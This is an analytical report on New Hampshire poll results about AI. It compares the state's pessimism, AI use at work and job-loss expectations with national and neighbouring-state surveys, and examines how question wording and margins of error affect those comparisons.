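The poll strongly supports the claim that most New Hampshire residents expect AI to harm the country. After accounting for weighting, the low end of the margin of error for the negative share was about 58% in October and 60% in May. Concern can also fairly be called broadly steady, if "steady" means that the surveys detected no clear change. Growth is possible, and perhaps slightly more likely than not, but the poll does not establish it.

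A more accurate headline would have been "Concern about AI remains high in New Hampshire as use at work grows". The UNH Survey Center was similarly cautious in the title of its June report. It described residents' view of AI as negative and claimed an increase only in their use of it. If a third wave of similar size put the negative outlook at 67%, six points above October, the claim that concern is growing would have good support.

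## Is New Hampshire more worried than the rest of the country?

New Hampshire could be somewhat more pessimistic about AI than the country as a whole, but the published figures are not enough to prove it. About 64% of its residents expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 39% of Americans in a national survey a few weeks later. Much of that 25-point gap may come from differences in the answer choices the two surveys offered.

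### The closest national survey

The 39% comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked what "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S. will be" over the next ten years. The UNH Survey Center asked almost the same question, judging by its abstracts. According to *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, the research company SSRS surveyed 1,320 adult citizens from 16 June to 19 July 2026, mostly online, with a few by phone. The margin of error is ±3.5 points, which accounts for a design effect of 1.67.

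The Annenberg Public Policy Center had put the same question to 1,330 people in the spring, most of whom answered again in the summer.

| Expected effect on the United States | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 7% | 8% |
| Somewhat positive | 11% | 10% |
| Equally positive and negative | 32% | 35% |
| Somewhat negative | 20% | 18% |
| Very negative | 22% | 21% |
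| Not sure | 9% | 8% |
| **Positive, combined** | 17% | 18% |
| **Negative, combined** | 42% | 39% |

(Some combined figures differ from the sum of their parts because of rounding.)

The New Hampshire survey took place between these two waves, so timing can't explain the gap. Age can't explain it either, because New Hampshire's population is older than the nation's and older Americans are less pessimistic about AI, which should make the state slightly less negative than average.

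### What a middle option does

In the summer, 43% of Annenberg's respondents took neither side. Most chose "equally positive and negative", and the rest were unsure. In New Hampshire the share was at most 36% and probably much lower, judging by the Maine poll. Some people might therefore call themselves negative in one survey but choose the middle in the other.

One way to compare the surveys is to leave out everyone who took neither side and calculate what share of the rest was negative. For the nation in the summer:

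39 / (39 + 18) = 39 / 57 = 68%

Maryland provides a useful check because its pollsters did not offer a middle option. UMBC Institute of Politics' *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) reported on an October 2025 survey of 810 adults by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. The pollsters asked the 781 who had heard at least a little about AI whether it would have a positive or negative impact on society. Fifty-eight percent said negative, 30% said positive, and 11% volunteered that they didn't know. Among those who took a side, 66% said negative. Maryland's overall negative share is 19 points higher than the nation's, but among people who took a side, the two differ by only about two points.

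The strength of people's answers also suggests that the middle option matters. In Maryland, 20% expected a "very negative" impact, almost the same as the 21% in the national survey. Nearly all of the difference was in the milder negative answer, which 38% gave in Maryland and 18% nationally. One would expect this if a middle option mainly attracts people without strong views. The "very negative" share would therefore be a better basis for comparing New Hampshire with the nation, but that figure is unavailable.

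A second national survey that offered a middle option had results similar to Annenberg's. In the February 2026 survey covered by Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative*, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one, according to a news report quoted in prorevnews' *Polls* (2026).

| Survey | Negative | Positive | Neither | Negative, among those who took a side |
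|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, June–July 2026 (Annenberg) | 39% | 18% | 43% | 68% |
| United States, February–March 2026 (Annenberg) | 42% | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| United States, February 2026 (Pew) | 40% | 16% | 44% | 71% |
| Maryland, October 2025 | 58% | 30% | 12% | 66% |
| Maine, May 2026 | About 60% | 22% | About 18% | About 73% |
| New Hampshire, May 2026 | About 64% | Unavailable | Unavailable | At least 64%; about 76% if 20% were positive |

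The last row is the least certain because it depends heavily on a missing figure, the share of New Hampshire residents who were positive. If that share was about 20%, as the Maine results suggest, 76% of those who took a side were negative. That would be about eight points above the national figure of 68%, with a margin of error for the difference of about 5.6 points after weighting. New Hampshire would be more pessimistic than the nation, though by much less than 25 points. If 23% of residents were positive, the difference would be within its margin of error, and if 30% were, there would be no difference. Maine's 73% is not clearly different from the nation's 68%.

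### Why the comparison could mislead

This method assumes that people who choose a middle option would split like everyone else if they had to take a side. If the 35% who chose Annenberg's middle option had split that way, about 24 points would have gone to the negative side, bringing the national negative total to 63%, almost exactly New Hampshire's figure. If they had split evenly, the total would have been about 57%, and if two-thirds had leaned positive, about 51%.

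There is some evidence that people in the middle would not split like the rest. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* broke down opinions on regulation by people's outlook on AI in the spring. Among people who expected a very negative impact, 83% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 57% of those who expected equally positive and negative effects and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. The middle group was therefore closer to the strongest optimists than to the strongest pessimists. This is only indirect evidence of how they would answer the main question, because optimists can want regulation too.

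The method would also mislead if the Survey Center did offer a middle option. New Hampshire residents would then have had a similar way to avoid taking a side and used it less, so more of the 25-point gap would be real. The option's wording would still matter, because someone who expects AI to bring both great benefits and great harm could easily choose "equally positive and negative" but might not call their view "neutral".

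A pollster could test the effect by offering the middle option to a random half of a sample. The two halves should hold the same opinions on average, so any difference in their answers beyond chance would come from the option.

There is little sign that New Hampshire residents are gloomier than other Americans about AI in medical care. The 53% who expected a positive effect is close to the 57% of Americans who told Annenberg that AI would benefit medical research and discoveries. It is higher than the 43% who told the Quinnipiac University Poll in March that AI would do more good than harm in health care, while 45% expected more harm. The three questions differed, but unusually pessimistic residents would probably have compared less favorably with at least one of the national results.

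### Vermont, Maine and New York

New Hampshire is easier to compare with Vermont and Maine because the UNH Survey Center polls all three states. The *Green Mountain State Poll* in Vermont uses a probability-based web panel like New Hampshire's. In October 2025, Vermont's negative outlook was close to New Hampshire's. In May 2026, the four-point gap between New Hampshire and Maine was smaller than the gap's margin of error of about 5.3 points after weighting. New Hampshire therefore doesn't stand out from its neighbors, although Maine seemed unusually gloomy in October.

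This agreement could mean that people in northern New England share a gloomy view of AI, or that the Center's question or panels produce more negative answers than other surveys do. The Center also polls Massachusetts, Connecticut and Rhode Island, but its list of 2026 reports includes none on AI from those states. A national survey using the Center's question would be the best test, but none is available.

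New Yorkers appear less negative about AI than New Hampshire residents. Siena Poll's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* covered 810 residents from 3 to 14 March 2026. Forty-three percent said the disadvantages of AI were too great, 37% said the advantages outweighed the disadvantages and 19% didn't know. The six-point lead for the negative answer is slightly smaller than its margin of error, so opinion may have been evenly divided. Of those who took a side, 54% were negative, compared with at least 64% in New Hampshire.

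But Siena asked about AI's advantages and disadvantages in general, not its effect on the country over ten years. A New Yorker who finds AI useful today could say that its advantages outweigh its disadvantages and still expect it to harm the country by 2036. Siena's sample also differed, because part of it was not probability-based. Siena reached 428 people through random phone numbers and took the other 382 from a commercial online panel. For both reasons, the Siena poll is weak evidence that New Yorkers are more optimistic than people in New Hampshire.

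### Concern, harm and speed

Other national polls have come closer to New Hampshire's 64%, and one matches it exactly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans said AI in the United States was developing too quickly. The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults for the poll from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a news story on the poll, gives the other answers as 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

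The match with New Hampshire is a coincidence. Someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want companies to develop it more slowly, and someone who expects more harm than good may not mind the pace. Ortutay and Sanders quoted Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque, who worried that AI would make people lazy and weaken their personal connections but said "the speed doesn't really bother me".

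The party breakdown also suggests that opinions about the speed of AI development are separate from expectations about its effects. Labow reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. In Annenberg's summer survey, the two parties were only five points apart on whether AI would harm the country. Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely to consider competition with China highly important, which may make some of them less willing to call the pace too fast, whatever effects they expect from AI.

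Even questions about speed can produce different results. In a poll published on 30 September, Quinnipiac University gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. The combined 77% is higher than the 64% who told AP-NORC that development was too fast. Asking what companies should do and mentioning safety probably made a slower pace more appealing.

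Quinnipiac's question about harm is closer to New Hampshire's, but it concerns people's own day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, 34% expected more good than harm, and 13% gave no opinion. Of those who took a side, 61% expected more harm, compared with 68% in the Annenberg survey. People may be somewhat less pessimistic about their own lives than about the country, though Quinnipiac's lack of a middle option could also explain the difference. The September poll's field dates and sample size are unavailable. Quinnipiac's March poll, which had a similar result, surveyed 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, with a margin of error of ±3.3 points including the design effect.

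People rate AI's effect on daily life much more favorably when the question is worded differently. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reported that 50% of voters in a Fox News poll considered AI a good thing in day-to-day life, and 37% considered it good for society. That poll covered only voters, was taken four months before Quinnipiac's March survey, and asked whether AI was good or bad rather than whether it would do more good or more harm.

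Concern is the easiest of these reactions to express, because a person can be concerned about something they think will probably turn out well. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned when asked, "How concerned are you about AI". Only 55% of the same people expected more harm than good in their daily lives, so at least 25% were concerned without expecting that. And 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both concerned and excited.

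Concern and outlook also vary differently with age. In the March poll, 78% of Generation Z adults, born from 1997 to 2008, were concerned about AI, as were 82% of baby boomers, born from 1946 to 1964. But people under 30 were 17 points more likely than those 65 and older to tell Annenberg that AI would harm the country. Older people seem roughly as worried about AI as young people, but fewer expect its overall effect to be negative.

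Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Fifty-two percent were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. Without the middle group, 85% were more concerned. Removing the middle answers brought the Maryland and Annenberg results close together because both surveys had asked about AI's effects, but it doesn't make Pew's result comparable because this Pew question asked about feelings.

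| What the question measured | When asked in 2026 | Answer | Share | Middle option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the country over ten years | June–July | Negative | 39% | Equally positive and negative |
| AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives | Published 30 September | More harm than good | 53% | None reported |
| Concern about AI | March | Very or somewhat concerned | 80% | None |
| Concern compared with excitement | June | More concerned than excited | 52% | Equally concerned and excited |
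| Speed of AI development | September | Too fast | 64% | About right |

Only the first row is suitable for a direct comparison with New Hampshire, and even that one needs the allowance for the middle option.

### Has the nation become more worried?

National opinion of AI seems to have worsened. In Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans who said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. If the earlier sample was about as large as the later one, the margin of error for the change is about 4.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Part of the increase came from people forming an opinion, because the share without one fell from 18% to 11%. Among those who took a side, the share expecting more harm than good rose from 54% to 62%.

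Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported a similar result from Bentley University and Gallup, whose polling found that nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Attitudes in that series had improved over the previous two years.

By contrast, the share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It has since stayed between 50% and 52%, and the two-point rise between June 2025 and June 2026 could easily be chance. Most people who are now mainly concerned may have come to that view three years ago, while expectations of harm continued to grow.

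More recent evidence is mixed. Annenberg's negative share did not change significantly between the spring and summer of 2026, and Quinnipiac's September result differed little from its March one. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* described growing alarm in a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. People can consider a risk very serious without expecting it to happen, so alarm could grow while the overall outlook stays the same.

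These trends are consistent with a small rise in New Hampshire's negative outlook or none. The increase Quinnipiac found happened sometime between April 2025 and March 2026, so some or all of it may have come before the Survey Center's first AI survey in October. Neither Annenberg nor Quinnipiac found a further increase after March, and the Survey Center did not poll New Hampshire again until late May.

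## Why has wider use of AI not improved the outlook?

The share of New Hampshire workers using AI on the job rose by 15 points between October 2025 and May 2026, far more than chance could explain, but the outlook on AI did not become less negative. Most of the new use was only occasional, and many users said they got little out of it.

### How often residents use AI

In October, 56% of the state's workers never used AI at work. By May, that share had fallen to 41%, according to NHPR. The share using it several times a week or more rose much less, from about 22% to about 25%. The share using it less often therefore rose from about 22% to about 34%, accounting for roughly 12 of the 15 points of growth in AI use at work.

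Nationally, the growth was in frequent use. Gallup, a polling company, regularly asks US employees about AI. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives the results for August 2025, when 23,068 employees took part. The table compares New Hampshire's results with these and two later Gallup results, taken from Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

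| Workers using AI on the job | At all | Several times a week or more | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 22% |
| New Hampshire, October 2025 | 44% | About 22% | About 22% |
| New Hampshire, May 2026 | 59% | About 25% | About 34% |
| United States, second quarter 2026 | 52% | 30% | 22% |
| United States, third quarter 2026 | 53% | 32% | 21% |

AI use in New Hampshire and the nation started out almost identical. By May, New Hampshire was six points above Gallup's third-quarter figure for any use and seven points below it for frequent use. Both gaps are larger than their margins of error, which after weighting are about five points for any use and four for frequent use.

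The questions differ, however. Gallup counts people who use AI at work at least "a few times a year", while New Hampshire's 59% seems to include everyone who did not answer "never", perhaps even people who had tried it once. The threshold can make a large difference. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) counted only people who used AI for work at least once a month, and 45% of workers qualified in its national survey that summer. Gallup's sample covers people who work for organizations, so it may also leave out some self-employed people whom the UNH Survey Center would count. These differences make the levels hard to compare, but they don't explain why the two sources agreed in 2025 and then diverged.

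Maine followed the national pattern. Palanza reported that the share of Maine workers who never used AI on the job fell from 49% to 42%, while the share using it several times a week rose by 10 points. Occasional use must have fallen by about three points.

Two-thirds of New Hampshire residents used AI in their personal lives in May, and 28% used it several times a week or more. For October, the only information available is the Center's statement that a majority used it at least sometimes. A similar share of Mainers, 69%, used AI in their personal lives, but only about 20% did so several times a week.

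### What they use it for

About half of New Hampshire residents who use AI for personal purposes used it for general information, questions and research. The next most common use was medical or health questions, at 27%, or about 18% of all residents. One in five used it for writing or cooking, 18% for home or car repair and 16% for entertainment. Fewer used it for organization (9%), financial advice (8%), life advice (7%) or therapy and companionship (4%).

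Google's Gemini was the most popular large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, among the state's AI users. Claude, made by Anthropic, had the highest rating from its users. The UNH Survey Center's abstract doesn't give the share using each model or the ratings. In Maine, the UNH Survey Center (2026) found that ChatGPT was the most popular and Claude was again the highest rated. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that ChatGPT also led nationally in a May survey by Elon University, with 43% of adults having used it in the past week, compared with 38% for Gemini and 9% for Claude.

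Claude's rating is hard to interpret. If 9% of the New Hampshire sample used it, the rating came from only about 110 people. People who seek out a less common model may also know more about AI, or like it more, than people who use whatever comes with their phone or search engine.

### Experience and productivity

In October, 55% of New Hampshire users called their experience with AI very or somewhat positive. In the title of its October report, the UNH Survey Center described residents as happy with their own experiences of AI but "gloomy" about its wider effects. By May, fewer than half were positive, although the two figures may cover different groups. Some of the rest may have given a neutral answer rather than a negative one.

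More than half of the New Hampshire residents who use AI at work said it had made "little or no difference" to their productivity. In Maine, a majority said it had made them more productive. The Center presumably asked only workers who use AI, since just 58% of working Mainers use it.

Frequency of use may explain some of the contrast between the two states. In Gallup's second-quarter survey, 45% of employees who used AI for one or two purposes said it had improved their productivity. The share rose to 66% for three or four purposes, 78% for five or six and 90% for seven or more. New Hampshire's many occasional users may resemble the first group, most of whom did not report a gain. But Kemp cautioned that this pattern does not prove that more uses bring more benefit, because employees who already find AI valuable may look for more ways to use it.

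The reported effect of AI on productivity also varies by type of job. Kemp found in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that 21% of leaders who use AI called its effect on their productivity extremely positive, compared with 13% of employees without a leadership role. Service workers and office support staff were more likely than others to report little or no effect, or a negative one.

AI can save a few people a lot of time while saving most people little. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of American workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. People who use a chatbot once a month have much less reason to be impressed by AI.

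### Users are less pessimistic than non-users

No figures are available on how New Hampshire residents' outlook varies with their use of AI, but surveys elsewhere show a clear relationship between the two. The Annenberg Public Policy Center grouped Americans by how often they had used AI in the past month, with "light" users having used it between once and a few times and "heavy" users many times or almost every day. *The Relationship Between AI Use and Concern About Its Societal Impact* (Grutzik, 2025) applies the same kind of analysis to the October 2025 Maryland poll.

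| Group | Expect a negative effect | Expect a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| United States, non-users | 54% | 9% |
| United States, light users | 40% | 14% |
| United States, heavy users | 29% | 29% |
| Maryland, never use AI | About 75% | 13% |
| Maryland, less than monthly | 65% | 21% |
| Maryland, weekly or monthly | 53% | 35% |
| Maryland, daily | 37% | 52% |

The national gap of 25 points between non-users and heavy users well exceeds its margin of error of about 10 points. It remained after the Annenberg Public Policy Center controlled for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. Having heard a lot about AI did not predict a better outlook once the researchers controlled for use. Grutzik's analysis had no such controls, so some of the Maryland gap may reflect differences in age or education.

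Some worries hardly vary with use. In the national survey, 68% of non-users and 69% of heavy users expected AI to harm personal privacy. In Maryland, 87% of people who never used AI were "very" concerned about misinformation and political propaganda, as were 72% of daily users. Concern about personal connections differed much more between the two groups, at 73% and 44%. New Hampshire residents worried most about elections, where false information is an obvious danger, so familiarity with chatbots may do little to relieve that worry.

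### How much improvement should we expect?

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that use caused the entire national gap. The effect on New Hampshire workers can then be estimated by applying the national percentages for non-users, light users and heavy users to the state's workforce in each wave:

October: 0.56 × 54 + 0.22 × 40 + 0.22 × 29 = 45.4

May: 0.41 × 54 + 0.34 × 40 + 0.25 × 29 = 43.0

The difference between the totals matters here, and it is only 2.4 points. The totals themselves are not estimates of New Hampshire's outlook, because the two surveys offered different answer choices. If two-thirds of adults work and the rest did not change how much they used AI, the statewide effect would be about 1.6 points. The true effect could be smaller, since some of the new users at work already used AI at home.

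The margin of error for a change between the two waves is about five points, so wider use could have improved the outlook slightly without the poll detecting it. A little bad news about AI would have been enough to cancel an improvement that small.

In Maine, frequent use grew and the outlook improved, but the growth in use explains little of the improvement. By the same calculation, Maine's changes in use would reduce the negative share among workers by only about two points, far less than the estimated fall of 12.

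### Does using AI change minds?

The gap between users and non-users may exist largely because people who dislike AI avoid it. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), which analyzed an earlier national survey, noted that a survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish this from the possibility that using AI changes people's attitudes toward it.

Attitudes probably affect use. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked people who don't use chatbots why they don't. Lack of interest was the most common major reason, given by six in ten, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. People doing very similar work often make different choices about using AI, so the type of work does not fully determine use either. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin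 and colleagues (2026) found that in most occupations and tasks where generative AI was in use, fewer than half of workers had adopted it.

Users may also differ from non-users in other ways that affect their outlook. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reported that people who use AI at work are more likely to have good jobs already. Someone with a secure and interesting job may be more hopeful about the future in general. Annenberg's controls for income and education would remove part of this difference, but they can't account for traits the survey didn't measure.

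Young adults use AI more than older people nationally and in Vermont, yet they are more pessimistic about it, so using AI does not reliably make people optimistic. Heavy users could still be more hopeful than non-users of the same age, but if so, something else must outweigh that effect among the young.

### When reluctant people start using AI

Satisfaction among users can fall even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a town has 100 workers, 44 of whom use AI, and 24 of those users have had a good experience. Then 15 more workers start using it, most of them reluctantly. Only four of the 15 have a good experience, and 12 expect AI to harm the country, as they did before they started. Everyone else keeps the same habits and opinions.

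| Invented town | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI | 44 | 59 |
| Users with a good experience | 24 of 44 (55%) | 28 of 59 (47%) |
| Users who expect harm | 20 of 44 (45%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |
| Non-users who expect harm | 44 of 56 (79%) | 32 of 41 (78%) |
| All workers who expect harm | 64 of 100 | 64 of 100 |

Use has risen by 15 points and satisfaction among users has fallen by eight, but the town's outlook has not changed. Users are still much less pessimistic than non-users, even though using AI has changed nobody's opinion of it. With these numbers, fewer than half of users would be satisfied if five or fewer of the 15 new users had a good experience.

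Something similar may have happened in reverse in the Annenberg surveys. Between spring and summer 2026, the share of Americans who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. The share with a negative outlook rose from 46% to 54% among non-users but fell from 47% to 40% among light users and from 34% to 29% among heavy users. It hardly changed among all respondents, most of whom answered both times. If some pessimistic users had stopped using AI, non-users would look gloomier and the remaining users more hopeful. However, the change within each group is small enough to be due to chance.

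This explanation fits New Hampshire's growth in occasional use, apparent drop in satisfaction and lack of any improvement in the outlook. But new users are not always reluctant. In Maine, the share of people who never used AI in their personal lives fell by 10 points, and optimism about AI grew.

### Use that people did not choose

Another possible explanation is that much of the new use was not entirely voluntary. Employers may require workers to use an AI tool or add one to software they already use. In Gallup's surveys, the share of employees saying their organization had integrated AI rose from 41% in the first quarter of 2026 to 47% in the second. Integration doesn't mean that employers required workers to use AI. By August, 49% of employees said their organization had integrated it, but only 32% used it several times a week.

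Search engines also show AI output to people who never asked for it. Gottfried and colleagues found in February that six in ten Americans read AI summaries in search results, while only about half used chatbots. Another 10% weren't sure whether they had read such summaries. In October the UNH Survey Center listed web searches among the three most common uses of AI in New Hampshire. Some residents may have reported new use in May because they had realized that a familiar search feature was AI.

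People who read an AI summary because it appears above their search results haven't shown enthusiasm for AI, and the experience may be too slight to affect their view of its future. This could partly explain the reluctance in the invented example, so both explanations may be right. No figures are available on how many New Hampshire residents use AI because of an employer's rules or a search engine's design.

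### Private benefit and public harm

People can also find AI useful but expect it to harm the country, as the New Jersey poll suggested. In Elon University's survey of 1,505 adults, 42% of users said AI had improved their critical thinking, while 8% said it had worsened it. But 55% of all adults were not confident that other people would remain able to think critically, and 69% said AI would weaken the bonds between people.

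Gottfried and colleagues found a milder contrast in Pew's February survey, where 31% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on themselves, compared with 40% for society. More people still expected AI to harm them personally than to benefit them. Users in the Elon survey also had mixed experiences, with 39% saying they were growing too dependent on AI for answers.

This explanation fits New Hampshire's October results better than its May ones. In October, most users were happy with AI, while most residents were pessimistic about its wider effects. By May, fewer than half reported a positive experience, and most workplace users saw little or no gain in productivity. Private benefit can explain why some satisfied users remained pessimistic, but many other users apparently benefited little.

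### Data that would tell the explanations apart

The best evidence would come from people who answered the poll in both October and May. The Survey Center could divide them into earlier users and new users and compare each person's two answers.

| Explanation | Pattern to look for | Additional question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant newcomers | Earlier users are as satisfied as before; newcomers are less satisfied and were already pessimistic in October | None |
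| Use without choice | Dissatisfaction is highest among people who did not choose to use AI | Why did you start, and could you stop? |
| Private benefit, public harm | Satisfied users still expect harm to the country | Will AI help or harm you personally? |
| Worsening experience | Earlier users are less satisfied than before | What changed? |

Even if 800 people answered both times, only about 530 would have jobs, and perhaps 80 of those would be new to using AI at work. After weighting, a percentage for a group that size has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the comparison could reveal only large differences.

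Other researchers have followed the same people over time. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) tracked 114 people for more than a year. Their self-assessed dependence on AI rose, while their positive and negative attitudes towards it both weakened. The group was small, but the results suggest that growing use may make people feel less strongly about AI without making them more favorable. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed employees of a state transportation department before and after an eight-week trial of an AI assistant. It recommended surveying again after six or twelve months to see whether any changes lasted, and recording how people actually used the tool.

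Surveying the same people over time still would not fully separate cause from effect, because someone who comes to like AI for another reason may then use it more. An employer could address this by giving an AI tool to a randomly chosen half of its staff and asking everyone several months later about AI's effect on the country. The two halves would be alike on average at the start, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would likely produce would be evidence that access to the tool had changed people's outlook.

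## Do residents expect AI to take jobs, including their own?

Most New Hampshire residents expect AI to take jobs, but most workers don't expect it to take theirs. In May 2026, 72% of residents thought AI would lead to fewer jobs, according to NHPR. About one in five working residents thought they were likely to lose their own job to AI within ten years, though the other four in five may include some who were unsure. After weighting, the margins of error are about 3.5 points for all residents and 4 points for workers.

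### Do the October and May questions match?

In October 2025, more than two-thirds of residents expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. The UNH Survey Center described workers as "split" on how AI would affect their own job security, but the percentage on each side is unavailable.

The question about jobs in general seems to have been much the same in October and May, but the question about people's own jobs apparently changed from AI's effect on job security to the likelihood of losing a job. Someone who expected AI to cut their hours or hold down their pay could have said in October that it would harm their job security, and in May that they were unlikely to lose their job. The two results therefore can't show whether workers became more worried about their own jobs.

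Maine's results suggest that the wording of the question could affect the answers. In October, one-third of working Mainers expected AI to harm their job security, according to the UNH Survey Center. In May, Palanza reported that 38% of those aged 35 to 49 and 22% of those aged 50 to 64 thought they were likely to lose their job to AI. The other age groups were lower still, so the share for all workers was almost certainly below 30%. Mainers may have become less worried, but asking about losing a job outright would probably produce a lower figure than asking about job security anyway.

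The table includes two national surveys by the Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked about concern rather than likelihood.

| Survey | Expect fewer jobs | Subject of the question about workers' own jobs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire, October 2025 | More than two-thirds | Effect on job security | "Split" |
| New Hampshire, May 2026 | 72% | Losing the job to AI within ten years | About 20% likely |
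| Maine, October 2025 | 70% | Effect on job security | About 33% expected harm |
| Vermont, October 2025 | About 70% | Effect on job prospects | Majority expected little or no difference |
| United States, April 2025 | 56% | Concern that AI may make the job obsolete | 21% concerned |
| United States, March 2026 | 70% | Concern that AI may make the job obsolete | 30% concerned |

### The same gap nationwide

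New Hampshire's 72% is close to the national figure. The Quinnipiac University Poll found in March 2026 that 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, 18% thought it would make little difference and 7% expected an increase. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* found that in June, 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Both national polls let people answer that AI would not make much difference, so their high figures aren't due to the lack of a middle option.

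Nationally, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would decrease job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The share of workers who were very or somewhat concerned about their own job rose from 21% to 30% over the same period. Both increases are larger than their margins of error. Much of the shift may have happened by October 2025, when about seven in ten people in Maine and Vermont already expected fewer jobs.

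New Hampshire's "one in five" is lower than the national 30%, but its workers don't necessarily feel safer, because a person can be somewhat concerned about losing a job and still think it unlikely.

### How both answers can be right

Suppose a state has 100 workers, AI removes 20 of their jobs, and every worker correctly predicts both the overall loss and whether their own job will go. A poll taken beforehand would find that 100% expected fewer jobs and 20% expected to lose their own, which is a wider gap than the one in New Hampshire.

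The gap could be even wider if nobody knew which jobs would go. If every worker had a 20% chance of losing their job, each could correctly say that they were unlikely to lose it. No worker polled would then expect to lose their job, even though a fifth of all workers would lose theirs.

For the same reason, New Hampshire's one in five does not mean that workers expect AI to take a fifth of all jobs. The average risk they see depends on what people mean by "likely" and "unlikely". If the fifth who answered "likely" put their risk at 60%, and everyone else put theirs at 5%, the average would be

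0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%

If the two groups had 90% and 30% in mind, the average would be 42%. The answers would look the same in the poll.

Employers can also cut jobs without laying anyone off, by not replacing workers who retire. This matters in New Hampshire because people aged 60 to 64 were the state's largest five-year age group in 2025, according to the New Hampshire Fiscal Policy Institute's *New Hampshire's Labor Market Improving in 2026, but Risks Remain* (2026). A 62-year-old office clerk may expect AI to do the job eventually, but only after the clerk has retired.

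### Do people underrate the risk to themselves?

The other reading is that workers recognize the danger to other people's jobs but not to their own. Psychologists call this optimism bias, the tendency to think bad events are more likely to happen to other people. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, called the gap a "Workforce Paradox" in 2025 and suggested a year later that people find it easier to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves "on the losing end".

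The New Hampshire poll can't show whether this is happening, since both answers can be reasonable. Researchers could get better evidence by asking workers to estimate, as percentages, their own chance of losing their job to AI and the chance for a typical person in the same occupation. If receptionists on average put their own risk at 10% but a typical receptionist's at 25%, they can't all be right, because the typical risk is the average of their individual risks. Researchers could also follow the same workers for ten years and compare their estimates with what happened.

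A quicker test is whether people in jobs more exposed to AI worry more. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, 32% of white-collar workers were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 22% of blue-collar workers. White-collar workers were also more likely to use AI in their jobs (49% against 18%). So workers seem to take some account of their own circumstances. But those at greater risk could worry more than others and still worry too little, and the share who were "very" concerned was the same in both groups, at 9%.

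Using AI may also reassure people too much. Most New Hampshire residents who use it at work have noticed little effect on their productivity, so they may think it is unlikely to replace them. But their employers may later buy systems much more capable than the chatbots they have tried.

### Middle-aged workers and Generation Z

The youngest adults in Maine were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on the country, but workers aged 35 to 49 were the most afraid for their own jobs. The 16-point gap between them and workers aged 50 to 64 is larger than its margin of error, which is roughly 11 points after weighting. The Annenberg survey showed a similar pattern nationally.

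Retirement probably explains part of the difference, because many workers over 50 will leave their jobs within ten years regardless of AI. People in their late thirties and forties have many working years left and may have spent years building skills that AI could devalue. Younger workers may expect to change jobs several times by 2036 anyway. No figures by age are available for New Hampshire workers.

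In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 71% of millennials, 67% of Generation X and 66% of baby boomers. But among employed respondents, only 26% of Generation Z were concerned about their own jobs, compared with 34% of millennials. Each group was small, so the eight-point difference could be chance, but there is no sign that young workers were the most worried about their own jobs.

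One reason may be that more Generation Z workers had jobs that current AI can't easily do. Only 21% of them used AI at work, compared with 37% of millennial workers. The question also left out people without a job, including students and graduates still looking for one, who may share the worries about job prospects found in the Harvard youth survey.

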